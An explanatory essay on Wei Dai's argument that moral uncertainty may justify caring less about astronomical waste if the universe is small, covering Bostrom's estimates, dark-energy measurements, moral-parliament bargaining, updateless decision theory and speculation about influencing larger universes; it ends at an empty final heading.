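# Wei Dai on whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about

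## Background: astronomical waste, the size of the universe and moral uncertainty

In October 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on the discussion forum LessWrong whether someone who is unsure about morality should stop caring about the vast resources that humanity might leave unused in space. Dai suggested that the part of such a person that cares most about those resources would earlier have traded away its influence in a universe as small as ours seems to be, in return for more influence if the universe turned out to be far larger. Many people prioritize preventing human extinction because of how much humanity stands to lose. If Dai's argument works, that loss is too small to count for much.

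### Bostrom's argument about delay and risk

Astronomical waste is the value lost when the resources of the reachable universe go unused because humanity settles it late or never. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) began with the energy that stars are now radiating into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives, so each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen.

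To estimate the loss from delay, Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which contains roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Machinery built around a single star might perform 10^42 operations (elementary steps of computation) per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 per second, or fewer. If a computer can host a mind with experiences like ours, the supercluster could run about 10^38 minds at once. At a century per life, 10^38 lives are lost for each century of delay, or about 10^29 every second. (Dividing by the three billion seconds in a century gives 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom rounded up.) For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, Bostrom also gave an estimate based on 10^10 biological humans around an average star. That would allow 10^23 people to live at a time, so delay would lose over 10^13 lives per second.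 Bostrom declined to rely on a published figure of 10^46 lives per century because it depended on a civilisation being able to use all the lost energy.

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Bostrom concluded that they should put safety well ahead of speed, although these numbers seem to give them an especially strong reason for haste. Humanity might never settle space because of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Suppose the resources stay usable for a billion years and yield value at a steady rate. Starting ten million years late would then forfeit 1% of the total, which is the same expected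 loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom estimated that a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The number of lives per second multiplies both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed would hold even if the estimate were off by twenty orders of magnitude. Absolute size starts to matter when a person has to divide time and money between total utilitarianism and other moral views. Bostrom considered one such view, on which people have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut some 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease but not obviously bigger. Bostrom added that some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled cosmos,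 in which case this view favours speed as well as safety. Someone torn between the two views has to decide how much weight to give the astronomical numbers.

### How much computation the universe allows

Dai's argument contrasts a small universe, which supports about 10^120 operations, with a large universe, which supports vastly more. Physicists once had a reasonable case that our universe could support an unlimited number. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) studied a universe that expands forever at an ever slower rate, and supposed that living things could adapt to lower and lower temperatures. The minimum energy needed to process a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so colder creatures could think using less energy. If they also slowed down as they cooled, a finite store of energy could sustain an endless series of thoughts.

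In 1998 two teams of astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, a property of empty space that pushes galaxies apart. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computation any future civilisation could do if dark energy is constant.

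They first estimated how much energy a civilisation could collect. In such a universe, everything beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recedes faster than light and can never be reached. They considered a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter to radiation and beam it home. Radiation from more than halfway to the horizon never arrives, so only an eighth of the volume is usable, and the expansion of space weakens the returning beams by another factor of eight on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy in the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

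The horizon also sets a minimum temperature. It bathes every observer in a faint glow, known as Hawking radiation, at

T = ħH / 2πk,

where H is the expansion rate, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the present expansion rate this comes to about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. No computer can stay colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration, and this is what blocks Dyson's strategy of cooling down forever. Processing one bit at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2, here about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so the most that the civilisation can ever process is

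3.5 × 10^67 / 2.6 × 10^-53 ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Strictly, then, the famous figure counts bits processed, and Dai's version in operations is a loose equivalent. At this precision the difference hardly matters. (Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* contains a number of similar size for something else, the operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed since the Big Bang.)

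Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a much lower figure, at least 10^85 operations. This is a deliberately cautious lower bound, based on what a civilisation could do with designs that engineers have already outlined, such as interstellar probes and shells of solar collectors that power computers with starlight. Krauss and Starkman's 10^120 is an upper bound set by physics. Most of the difference comes from temperature. A civilisation that waits for space to cool from today's 3 degrees above absolute zero to its minimum temperature would need about 10^30 times less energy to process each bit.

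### Whether dark energy is constant

The ceiling of 10^120 depends on dark energy staying constant, and since early 2024 astronomers have had some reason to doubt that it does. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 if the density never changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the distances of millions of galaxies to trace how fast space expanded at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) compared a constant w of −1 with a w that changes over time. Combined with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, the galaxy data favoured a changing w at 3.1 sigma. Noise alone would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries. Adding supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance, raised the figure to as much as 4.2 sigma.

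The case for changing dark energy has weakened somewhat since. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, reported that better calibration of the supernovae had lowered the strongest result to 3.2–3.4 sigma. They calculated that 3.2 sigma would give someone who began with no preference odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, and called this "not something you would bet the house on". Physicists usually want 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found 2.2 sigma in the Dark Energy Survey's own data and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI and the microwave background. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, two of the three main supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma.

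On the other side, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, described a new supernova catalogue that also favours change. In late November, Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, found a 2.4 sigma preference for change without using the microwave background. Several of these results reuse the same DESI distances and overlapping sets of supernovae, so they are far from independent and can't simply be added up. Experts disagree sharply. In Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the DESI result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that its result is not a fluke.

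The computation bound depends on how dark energy behaves over the next many billions of years. If w were to stay below −1, the expansion would accelerate ever faster and, as Krauss and Starkman noted, the bound would be much lower. The recent measurements suggest that dark energy is now fading, which would raise the bound. In the example that Lahav and Shah plotted, matter outweighs dark energy again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion rate then declines towards zero. There would be no permanent horizon and no fixed minimum temperature, so the derivation of 1.35 × 10^120 would fail. But the plot extrapolates a two-parameter formula fitted to past data, and the same formula has w below −1 in earlier epochs, which the simplest physical models of dark energy do not allow. The plot is therefore weak evidence about the distant future, even if dark energy is changing now.

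Even without the number, computation could still be finite. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe, except possibly through exotic effects of strong gravity. If dark energy fades, the result would be a flat universe dominated by matter, and they argued that life there ends up either in isolated regions with finite energy or inside an enormous black hole. A computer that never erases anything can in principle run on almost no energy, which is a loophole in the bit-counting argument. They replied that a finite memory eventually fills up, so a mind must either erase, which uses energy, or repeat thoughts it has already had. This argument is looser than the horizon calculation because it depends on guesses about what machines can do and what consciousness requires.

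In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) likewise concluded that the value we can reach is finite unless current physics is wrong in specific ways. Their limit on reachable matter, though, depends on the standard cosmology, in which dark energy is constant.

The claim that our universe allows only finite computation is fairly well supported, but the specific limit of 10^120 is less certain than it was in 2014. This doesn't undermine Dai's argument, because Dai chose the numbers for illustration. The argument requires only that a much larger universe was once a serious possibility and that ours now looks small by comparison. If anything, the DESI results make it a little harder to consider the question settled.

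### Moral uncertainty and updateless decisions

Dai's argument also relies on an account of how to act under moral uncertainty, when a person is unsure which moral theory is correct. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

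Suppose a woman has a free weekend and a $2,000 bonus. She gives a probability of 40% to the view that family comes first, 35% to the view that she should help whoever needs it most, and 25% to the view that her time and money are hers to enjoy. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the 40 for family badly want her to visit her parents and would mildly prefer that she save the money for her children. The 35 for helping others badly want the bonus to go to charity and hardly mind what she does with the weekend. The other 25 want a holiday. No group has a majority, so the family delegates and the helping delegates agree to support each other, and she visits her parents and gives the bonus away, by 75 votes to 25. If she had followed only her most probable view, the charity would have got nothing. Dai noticed that delegates could also trade votes across possibilities, giving up influence if the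 world turns out one way in exchange for more influence if it turns out another.

Once the facts are known, one side of such a trade has to give up what it promised and can expect nothing more in return, which raises the question of whether it should still keep the deal. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009, picks the policy that looked best before learning the present evidence and sticks to it afterwards.

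In a standard case, a very reliable predictor of people's choices tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor has truthfully explained all this and is asking for the money. Paying now gains you nothing, and under most theories of rational choice you should refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent who follows UDT therefore pays the $100, with no prospect of getting it back. In Dai's argument, learning that the universe is small corresponds to the coin landing tails, and the concern for astronomical waste must give something up.

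## The case for giving up influence in a small universe, and the objections

Dai introduced the argument with a bargain between Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think our universe is equally likely to be small, supporting only 10^120 operations, or large, supporting at least 3^^^3. The number 3^^^3 is finite but far too big to write out. It is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing more than seven trillion 3s.

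Tom agrees to give Eve everything he owns, $1,000,000, if the universe turns out to be small. Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Eve's expected gain is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000.

Tom expects to lose the same sum, but he cares about what the money can do. He wants to spend it on raising the chance that humanity comes safely through the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and so gets to use the universe's resources. If a dollar does g times as much good in the large universe as in the small one, Tom gains when $100,000 × g is more than $1,000,000, or g is above 10. If a dollar shifts humanity's chances by roughly the same amount in either universe, g is about the ratio of their sizes, which is far above 10, so the deal is very good for Tom. Dai made up the figures for convenience, and the argument depends only on g being large.

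### The same bargain inside one person

Someone who is unsure about morality may give some weight to both Tom's outlook and Eve's. By Dai's reasoning, the delegates in that person's moral parliament would make a similar deal, with votes in place of dollars. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) allows delegates to trade votes. It suggests that they bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Each vote then counts equally, whether or not it completes a majority, which makes Dai's trade easy to calculate.

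Suppose theories A and B have half the votes each, and the odds of a small or a large universe are even. A's delegates care about astronomical waste and value influence k times as much in the large universe. B's delegates value it equally in both. A's delegates offer all their votes in the small universe for an extra share x of the votes in the large one. They gain if kx is more than 0.5, and B's delegates gain if x is less than 0.5, so both sides want the deal when

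0.5/k < x < 0.5.

With k = 10, both sides gain if B gives up between 5 and 50 percentage points of the vote in the large universe in exchange for all of A's votes in the small one. If B gives up 20 points, A's delegates have 70% of the votes in the large universe and none in the small one. If full control of the small universe is worth 1 to each side, the deal raises A's expected value from 2.75 to 3.5 and B's from 0.5 to 0.65. Then astronomers discover that the universe is small, so B's delegates control the parliament.

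Dai's own parliament had made no such deal. Dai reported still caring about astronomical waste, even when pretending to be certain of the 10^120 limit, and guessed that the parliament had been inactive or that its delegates were not smart enough. Dai ended the post with two questions and answered neither. Should Dai follow updateless decision theory (UDT), act as if the delegates had made the deal, and stop caring about the waste? If not, should the delegates start making such deals now, while cosmology and the physics of computation are still uncertain? Four years later, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai restated the argument and added that a total utilitarian "may not buy" it, for various reasons.

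### Whether moral theories should trade

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the parliament might be a bad model of how people think, or of how they should. Dai had become more sceptical of the parliament for the same reason, but replied that the problem would affect other methods too. If moral theories can't trade, a person will sometimes choose an option even though every theory they take seriously ranks an alternative as better or no worse. In the example above, keeping the votes equal in both universes yields 2.75 for A and 0.5 for B, when 3.5 and 0.65 were available. A parliament that forbids trades therefore gives up what economists call Pareto optimality, where no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

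This reply is strong, but it doesn't cover every alternative. The most popular one is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strongly each theory favours it, weighting the scores by the theories' probabilities, and picking the option with the highest total. If a future life counts the same wherever it is lived, the scores under total utilitarianism are huge in both small and large universes. Total utilitarianism then outweighs most other views in both, so this method gives no reason to reduce its influence in a small universe. Many philosophers dislike this result because a theory with a tiny probability can determine every decision if its stakes are large enough, a problem they call fanaticism.

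A common remedy is to rescale the theories so that their scores are equally spread out. Dai's puzzle returns if the rescaling covers every option a person might have faced in any universe. Nearly all of total utilitarianism's spread comes from the large universe, so rescaling shrinks the stakes in ours to almost nothing. Someone can therefore avoid Dai's conclusion by accepting fanaticism, but anyone who insists on giving each theory equal influence will have trouble avoiding it.

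Another commenter raised a dilemma about how often the parliament should meet. If it meets afresh for each decision, it can't trade a vote today for a vote next year, so it misses deals that would be better according to every theory. If it meets once to settle a whole life's policy, it can make those deals, but nobody could work out its decision in practice, and it is unclear how it should respond when the person learns more about ethics. Newberry and Ord describe almost the same dilemma. They propose convening the parliament for the kinds of decision where it seems natural, which is practical but gives up some of the gains from trade.

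Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how large those gains can be. Their character Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction money. Common sense slightly favours the homeless and is strongly against killing. The scores for each combination are:

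| Jenny's choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If the theories' delegates bargain over each choice separately, neither side has anything to offer the other, and Jenny should toss a coin both times, which is worth 0 on average to each theory. If they bargain over both choices at once, each side concedes the choice it cares less about, and Jenny lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory. Dai's deal works the same way, except that the delegates trade across possible universes instead of across decisions. A parliament that first meets after astronomers have measured the universe can't make this deal, because one side no longer has anything to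 offer in return.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give a rule for choosing among the deals that both sides would accept. The rule, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution, starts from what each theory would get if negotiations failed. With equal probabilities, it picks the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, so that gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). They don't discuss universes of different sizes, but their rule can be applied to theories A and B. If the votes stay equal when talks fail, A's gain from the deal is half of kx − 0.5 and B's is half of 0.5 − x. The product is largest at

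x = 0.25 + 0.25/k.

When k is very large, A's delegates get about 75% of the votes in the large universe. Selling only some of their small-universe votes would give a smaller product, so under the rule they sell all of them. The leading formal model of bargaining between moral theories therefore supports the first half of Dai's argument.

Philosophers still dispute whether bargaining is the right model. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because the verdict from bargaining depends so heavily on whether choices are considered one at a time or together. By the published version of 2024, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant quote in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

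Dai read the 2019 draft and found nothing in it about the puzzle. In richard_ngo's (2019) Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the puzzle a "central open problem" for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and found it strange that philosophers had done so little work on it. John Maxwell suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that none cares more than another about the distant future, but suspected that similar problems would come back in another form. They would for someone whose second theory puts family first. A larger universe doesn't contain more of that person's relatives, so that person has a reason to trade even if every delegate cares equally about all times.

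### Whether the universe has turned out to be small

Some commenters rejected the premise that our universe is small. One argued that it is almost certainly infinite, since observers like us would be much more common in infinite universes, and that any chance of infinite computation makes the expected amount infinite. Others replied that accelerating expansion puts most of the universe permanently out of reach, even if it is infinite. Dai's argument concerns what a civilisation can use, so this reply holds as long as the acceleration continues. The appeal to expected amounts is also flawed. If any chance of an infinite outcome counts, the expected value of every action is undefined, because each action has some chance of infinite good and some chance of infinite harm, and infinity minus infinity has no defined value.

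A more modest objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that nobody is certain how much computation the universe allows, so delegates can only make deals about what the evidence will show. Suppose the evidence has a 10% chance of being misleading, whichever way it points. A's delegates would then value influence highly even if the universe looks small, because there is a 10% chance that it is large. They would value influence only about nine times as much if the universe looks large (90% against 10%), however enormous a large universe would be. At even odds a deal is still possible, but it is less lopsided. A's delegates would now insist on at least 5.6 extra percentage points of the vote if the universe looks large in return for their votes if it looks small, when before they would have accepted almost nothing.

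### Whether a deal that nobody made is binding

Everything so far concerns whether the delegates would have agreed. Dai's conclusion also requires a person to honour an agreement that they never made.

One commenter objected that a moral parliament shouldn't redistribute influence unconditionally, because it needs to stay responsive to later discoveries. But the deal between A and B is already conditional on a discovery, and specifies who gets the votes in each case. Another commenter added that B's delegates want A's to have less power whatever happens, while A's delegates are glad to lose power in a small universe if they gain it in a large one. Both therefore agree to ignore A's concerns if the future turns out to be limited. The first commenter's objection is stronger when the discovery is about ethics. Suppose someone learns that the universe is small and later becomes 90% confident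 in total utilitarianism. It would be strange for them to ignore total utilitarianism because of a deal their delegates would have signed when it had only half the votes. The deal could include terms for every way their moral views might change, but nobody has worked out those terms.

Another objection is that B's delegates may be unable to deliver the extra effort for the far future that they owe in a large universe, because a person who already works hard for it may burn out if pushed further. A's delegates would then get nothing in return, so they shouldn't give anything up in a small universe. That may be true for someone at the limit of what they can do, but the objection is weak for everyone else because A's delegates need so little in return. If they value influence a million times as much in the large universe, an extra 0.00005% of the votes there would compensate them for losing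 all their votes in the small one. Most people could manage that by donating slightly more money.

The same commenter doubted that imaginary deals were needed. A philanthropist who splits a budget evenly between present needs and the long-term future should give more to the future if the universe turns out to be large and less if it turns out to be small, because the opportunities have changed. This argument gets the direction right, but the size of the shift matters more. Considered alone, a universe that supports 10^120 operations still has room for vastly more lives than exist today, and Bostrom's case for putting safety first fully applies to it. Ordinary updating might reduce the philanthropist's long-term giving somewhat, but only a deal could reduce it to nothing.

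The philosopher Harry Lloyd gives the most developed reply. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, he proposes that each theory should own a share of a person's resources in proportion to its probability, and that the theories should be free to trade. Plant (2022) had proposed a similar scheme in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Dai raised the puzzle in the forum discussion of it. Lloyd agreed that the worry was serious, since a person bound by old deals would be ruled by "the dead hand of her past empirical evidence". He would honour only the deals that the theories would have made earlier if they had had today's evidence. If A's delegates had known that the universe is small, they would never have sold their votes in it, so they keep them.

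Lloyd's rule blocks Dai's conclusion, and it fits the common feeling that people should act on what they now know. But it also rules out every bet on an unknown fact, because the loser can always point out that it wouldn't have bet if it had known the result. Under the rule, A and B are back at 2.75 and 0.5, worse off by their own standards than if they could have committed themselves. The rule therefore gives up the Pareto optimality that Dai used to defend trading.

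The dispute is over whether to follow the policy that looked best in advance or take the action that looks best now, which is the choice UDT was designed to address. When someone on LessWrong asked what was wrong with following UDT here, Dai knew of no specific argument against it but had several general doubts. He found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought UDT might be wrong. Even if it is right, he said, no one knows what it implies for human beings or how to state its mathematics in full, which would require a theory of logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that pure reasoning could settle, such as the digits of a large calculation.

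The coin-and-predictor case has stated odds and payoffs, but a person looking back on their old views about cosmology has only a vague memory of how likely a large universe once seemed. There is also no predictor. Giving up influence here is matched by a gain elsewhere only if the same person, in a large universe, would have reasoned the same way and honoured the other half of the bargain. Someone who has never lived by such deals has little reason to think they would have. This is a good reason to answer no to Dai's first question, at least for people who don't already follow UDT in the rest of their lives.

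This objection has less force against the second question, about deals from now on. Astronomers may find out within decades whether dark energy is constant or fading. A person could resolve today, in writing, to care less about astronomical waste if it is constant and more if it is fading. The terms would then be definite, and the person would have good evidence of how they would behave in either case. They might still be tempted to back out after the results, but doing so would break a resolution they had really made, which most people consider worse than declining to honour one they only might have made.

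### A deal made before anyone knows any physics

A writer who uses the name Larks later put forward a more general version on the Effective Altruism Forum, crediting Dai as the probable inspiration. Larks imagined moral theories bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, before they know such things as how much influence the person they guide will have. Some theories care mostly about whether each individual behaves well, which matters equally for everyone. Others care about total impact, and a few people have far more impact than the rest. In Larks's illustration, the least influential 75% of people account for only about 38% of all impact. If the theories start with equal influence over everyone, they can agree that the theory about personal conduct will guide those people while the theory about impact guides the other 25%. The conduct theory's share of what it cares about then rises from 50%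 to 75%, and the impact theory's share rises from 50% to 62%.

Larks applied the same reasoning to the size of the world. Behind a veil that hides all of physics, theories that add up value across the universe would trade influence in small worlds for influence in large ones. Since we have learned that the world we can affect is finite, we should now give those theories less weight. This version doesn't depend on anyone's personal history, whereas in Dai's version a person who never took a large universe seriously has no deal to honour. Larks wrote of reducing either our credence in these theories or their influence, but only reducing their influence makes sense, because a bargain over who decides is not evidence about which theory is true.

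Larks noted that how much influence the theories lose depends on the balance of bargaining power behind the veil. In the two-theory model, suppose the large universe had a probability of only 1%. B's delegates would then care very little about their votes in it, and A's delegates could get all of those votes in exchange for slightly more than half a percentage point of their own votes in the small universe. But if B's delegates bargained harder, A's delegates could still lose all 50 points. Assuming that the two sides make every mutually beneficial trade, A's delegates are certain to lose all their votes in the small universe only if the large one is at least as probable as A. Someone who gave total utilitarianism 30% and a large universe 50% would meet that condition. With the percentages reversed, the result would depend on how the delegates bargained.

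Infinite worlds make the outcome more extreme. If there is any chance of influencing one, a theory that adds up value might give up all its influence in every finite world in exchange for that chance. Larks admitted that this might look like fanaticism, but pointed out that such theories would strongly favor the trade. Larks also gave three reasons why it might never happen. Infinite worlds could be logically impossible. Influence in them could be worthless, because adding to an infinite total doesn't make it larger, in which case these theories would do better to keep their votes in finite worlds. And a theory that values size even more steeply could outbid them for the largest worlds.

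Larks suggested that the parties might agree to spend heavily on physics research, much as traders pay auditors, because so much would depend on how large the universe turned out to be. Research could show who won the bet, but not what odds the parties should have agreed to. Those odds depend on the probability that someone who knows no physics should assign to a large universe, and nobody has a good way of estimating that.

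## The case for looking to larger universes, and the dispute over how much they matter

Dai wrote *Beyond Astronomical Waste* for total utilitarians who won't honour a trade that nobody made, and who still care about the resources our universe could waste. Dai suggested that far more may be at stake for them, because richer universes may exist and our decisions may affect what happens in them.

In the 2014 argument, the large universe is a way ours might have turned out but apparently didn't. The 2018 argument depends on large universes that exist in addition to ours. Someone who accepts the 2014 argument would put less effort into the far future. Accepting the 2018 argument would instead mean wanting our descendants to survive and then look beyond their own universe.

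### How decisions here might matter elsewhere

Dai started from the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, taking it to mean that every mathematical structure exists as its own universe. (Dai later noted that Tegmark now uses the name for a narrower claim, that our universe is a mathematical structure.) If every structure exists, some universes support vastly more computation than ours, and some of those probably contain computers running simulations of our universe, including us.

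Dai suggested that people inside a simulation might be able to leave it by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also release them out of kindness, or because they want someone to talk to. A very large universe could contain a simulation that arose by accident, and a flaw in the computer might be enough to escape from that too.

Our decisions could also matter in universes that don't simulate us. Superintelligent beings there might predict our decisions by reasoning about us, and act on their predictions. Dai also considered universes with halting oracles, imaginary devices that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do in every case. If someone asks an oracle a question whose answer depends on our decisions, those decisions affect what that person does next. A commenter objected that Tegmark's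 hypothesis doesn't imply halting oracles, and that a version limited to computable universes rules them out. Dai replied that they exist somewhere if all mathematical structures do, so our decisions could matter through oracles only under the broadest version of the hypothesis.

Dai imagined that a superintelligence descended from our civilisation would spend part of our universe's resources searching for richer universes that our decisions could affect, and then work out what to do about them. Dai thought the superintelligence could very easily get this wrong. It might never think of the possibility, miscalculate its expected value, or misjudge how good or bad the strange things in another universe are, and no experiment could reveal the mistake.

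Dai's idea differs from Bostrom's better-known simulation argument. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to be able to simulate their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Bostrom's simulators presumably live in a universe like ours at a later date, so we might gain little extra by joining them, whereas Dai's live in universes with far more room.

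A commenter pointed out that the two ideas interact. If we are probably in an ancestor simulation, we may have to get through several layers of worlds like ours before we reach a rich one. Dai answered that rich universes would also be simulating us directly. We make the same decision in all the simulations at once, so the layered ones don't reduce what we can achieve through the direct ones. On second thought, Dai added that people in the layered simulations would also spend resources on the attempt. A superintelligence could reduce this use of resources by waiting, since worlds like ours presumably simulate only the historically interesting periods. The commenter agreed.

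### Pascal's mugging

In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^3 people unless you hand over $5. The threat is almost certainly empty, but 3^^^3 is so large that the expected number of deaths is still enormous unless you put the chance that the threat is real below about 1 in 3^^^3, and it is hard to justify so much confidence about anything. Most people are sure that you shouldn't pay, but they don't agree on why. Escaping into a larger universe looks similar, with a small chance of success and an unimaginably large prize.

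Dai thought a solution to Pascal's mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave a simulation, but doubted that the two cases were similar enough to make this very likely. Dai's main answer was that we don't have to give anything up yet. Dai proposed first putting our civilisation in a position to work out the right thing to do, and only then acting. This is a good answer if getting into that position takes little sacrifice or is worth doing anyway. It is weaker if the preparations take a large sacrifice, because we would then be giving up a sure good today for an enormous but improbable prize, as in Pascal's mugging.

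Another commenter thought that people may be unable to care about anything much bigger than an exponential, and noticed that this would make muggers easier to test. You could ask the mugger to control how a series of coin flips lands. A fraud has about a 1 in 10^120 chance of passing 400 flips, so an hour of flipping could provide enough evidence for a stake of 10^120 lives. No feasible number of flips could provide enough for 3^^^3. The commenter suspected that this limit on caring was too convenient to be true.

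### Whether larger universes hold most of the value

The same commenter raised a more basic objection. If value follows a measure, a weighting of universes with a finite total, our universe might already have much more than 1/3^^^3 of that total, which would limit what a total utilitarian could gain elsewhere. One candidate is algorithmic probability, which favours universes with short descriptions. Each extra binary digit in the shortest program that generates a universe roughly halves its weight. If ours took 100 digits, its weight would be about 1 in 10^30, so other universes could matter at most about 10^30 times as much as ours, which is far less than 3^^^3 times.

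Dai replied by distinguishing bounded from unbounded total utilitarianism. In a bounded version, value has an upper limit, either because extra lives can add only so much or because a measure has a finite total. Dai saw no reason why larger universes couldn't still offer at least several orders of magnitude more value than ours, unless the limit is particularly low. The commenter agreed and objected only to using 3^^^3 as the comparison.

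Dai admitted that it isn't clear how an unbounded version can work formally. A universe with 3^^^3 people might need only a thousand more binary digits to describe than ours. If so, it would be about 10^301 times less probable, which does almost nothing to offset a population of 3^^^3. For every universe there is a bigger one that contributes even more to the expected total, so the sum doesn't converge and can't be used to compare actions. Informally, Dai thought that if an unbounded theory can work at all, it very likely favours trying to influence richer universes.

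A second critic, who was harder to persuade, called a cap on the number of people who count "kind of wacky" and didn't see why a measure would give larger universes most of the weight. Dai answered that density matters more than size. Many plausible measures spread their weight over the regions of space and time within a universe. In a universe that supports only 10^120 operations, over 99% of that weight would fall on regions that contain nothing of value. The critic replied that other measures don't depend on location, and that these would dominate in sparse universes like ours. Someone who is unsure which measure is right has to consider many of them, and the wider the range, the closer the large universe's advantage gets to zero.

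Dai then proposed a thought experiment. Suppose that our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations, and that we can't affect any other universe. What share of the delegates in your moral parliament who care about astronomical waste would find the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable? Dai said more than 80%, and the critic said perhaps 50% or 60%.

That gap looks small, but the critic's main concern was how to combine the delegates' views. Suppose half of them consider the large universe 100 times as valuable as the small one, and half consider the two equal. If the small universe counts as 1, the large one is worth 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. If the large universe counts as 1 instead, the small one is worth 0.01 or 1, which averages 0.505, so changing only the unit makes the large universe worth about twice as much as the small one rather than 50.5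 times as much. Philosophers call this the two-envelope problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another and a careless average makes whichever one you aren't holding look 25% better. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* is about the same problem in comparisons of welfare across animal species.

The table shows how much more valuable the large universe appears under each choice of unit if the remaining delegates value the two universes equally.

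| Delegates who say 100 times | Small universe counts as 1 | Large universe counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 60% | 60.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 80.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 90.1 times | 9.2 times |

The critic told Dai that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the two are equal shouldn't end up with a ratio of 100. With the large universe as the unit, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if the other 90% of delegates say 3^^^3. The critic later used a ratio of 5, and Dai asked where it came from. The critic didn't explain, but 5 is the limit this method gives for Dai's own estimate of 80%.

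Neither unit is correct, because the theories share no common scale. Dai preferred to give each way of spreading value over a universe its own delegates, in proportion to its plausibility, and have them bargain like any other delegates instead of averaging the theories. Another commenter gave an extreme example of fanaticism, a theory that multiplies total wellbeing by an exponential function of the population and so would eventually outweigh every rival in a growing civilisation. The commenter proposed rescaling the theories first, which Dai had assumed people would do.

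The critic accepted that many delegates would care more about larger universes, but denied that this should change much, because larger universes seem far harder to influence than our own, except through trade. If an attempt to escape a simulation has a one in a million chance of success, the prize has to be a million times as valuable to compensate. Ratios of 5 or 100 are far too small for that, so Dai needs either much higher ratios or much better chances. This is the stronger part of the critic's case because it doesn't depend on settling the two-envelope problem.

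### What our universe might be worth in trade
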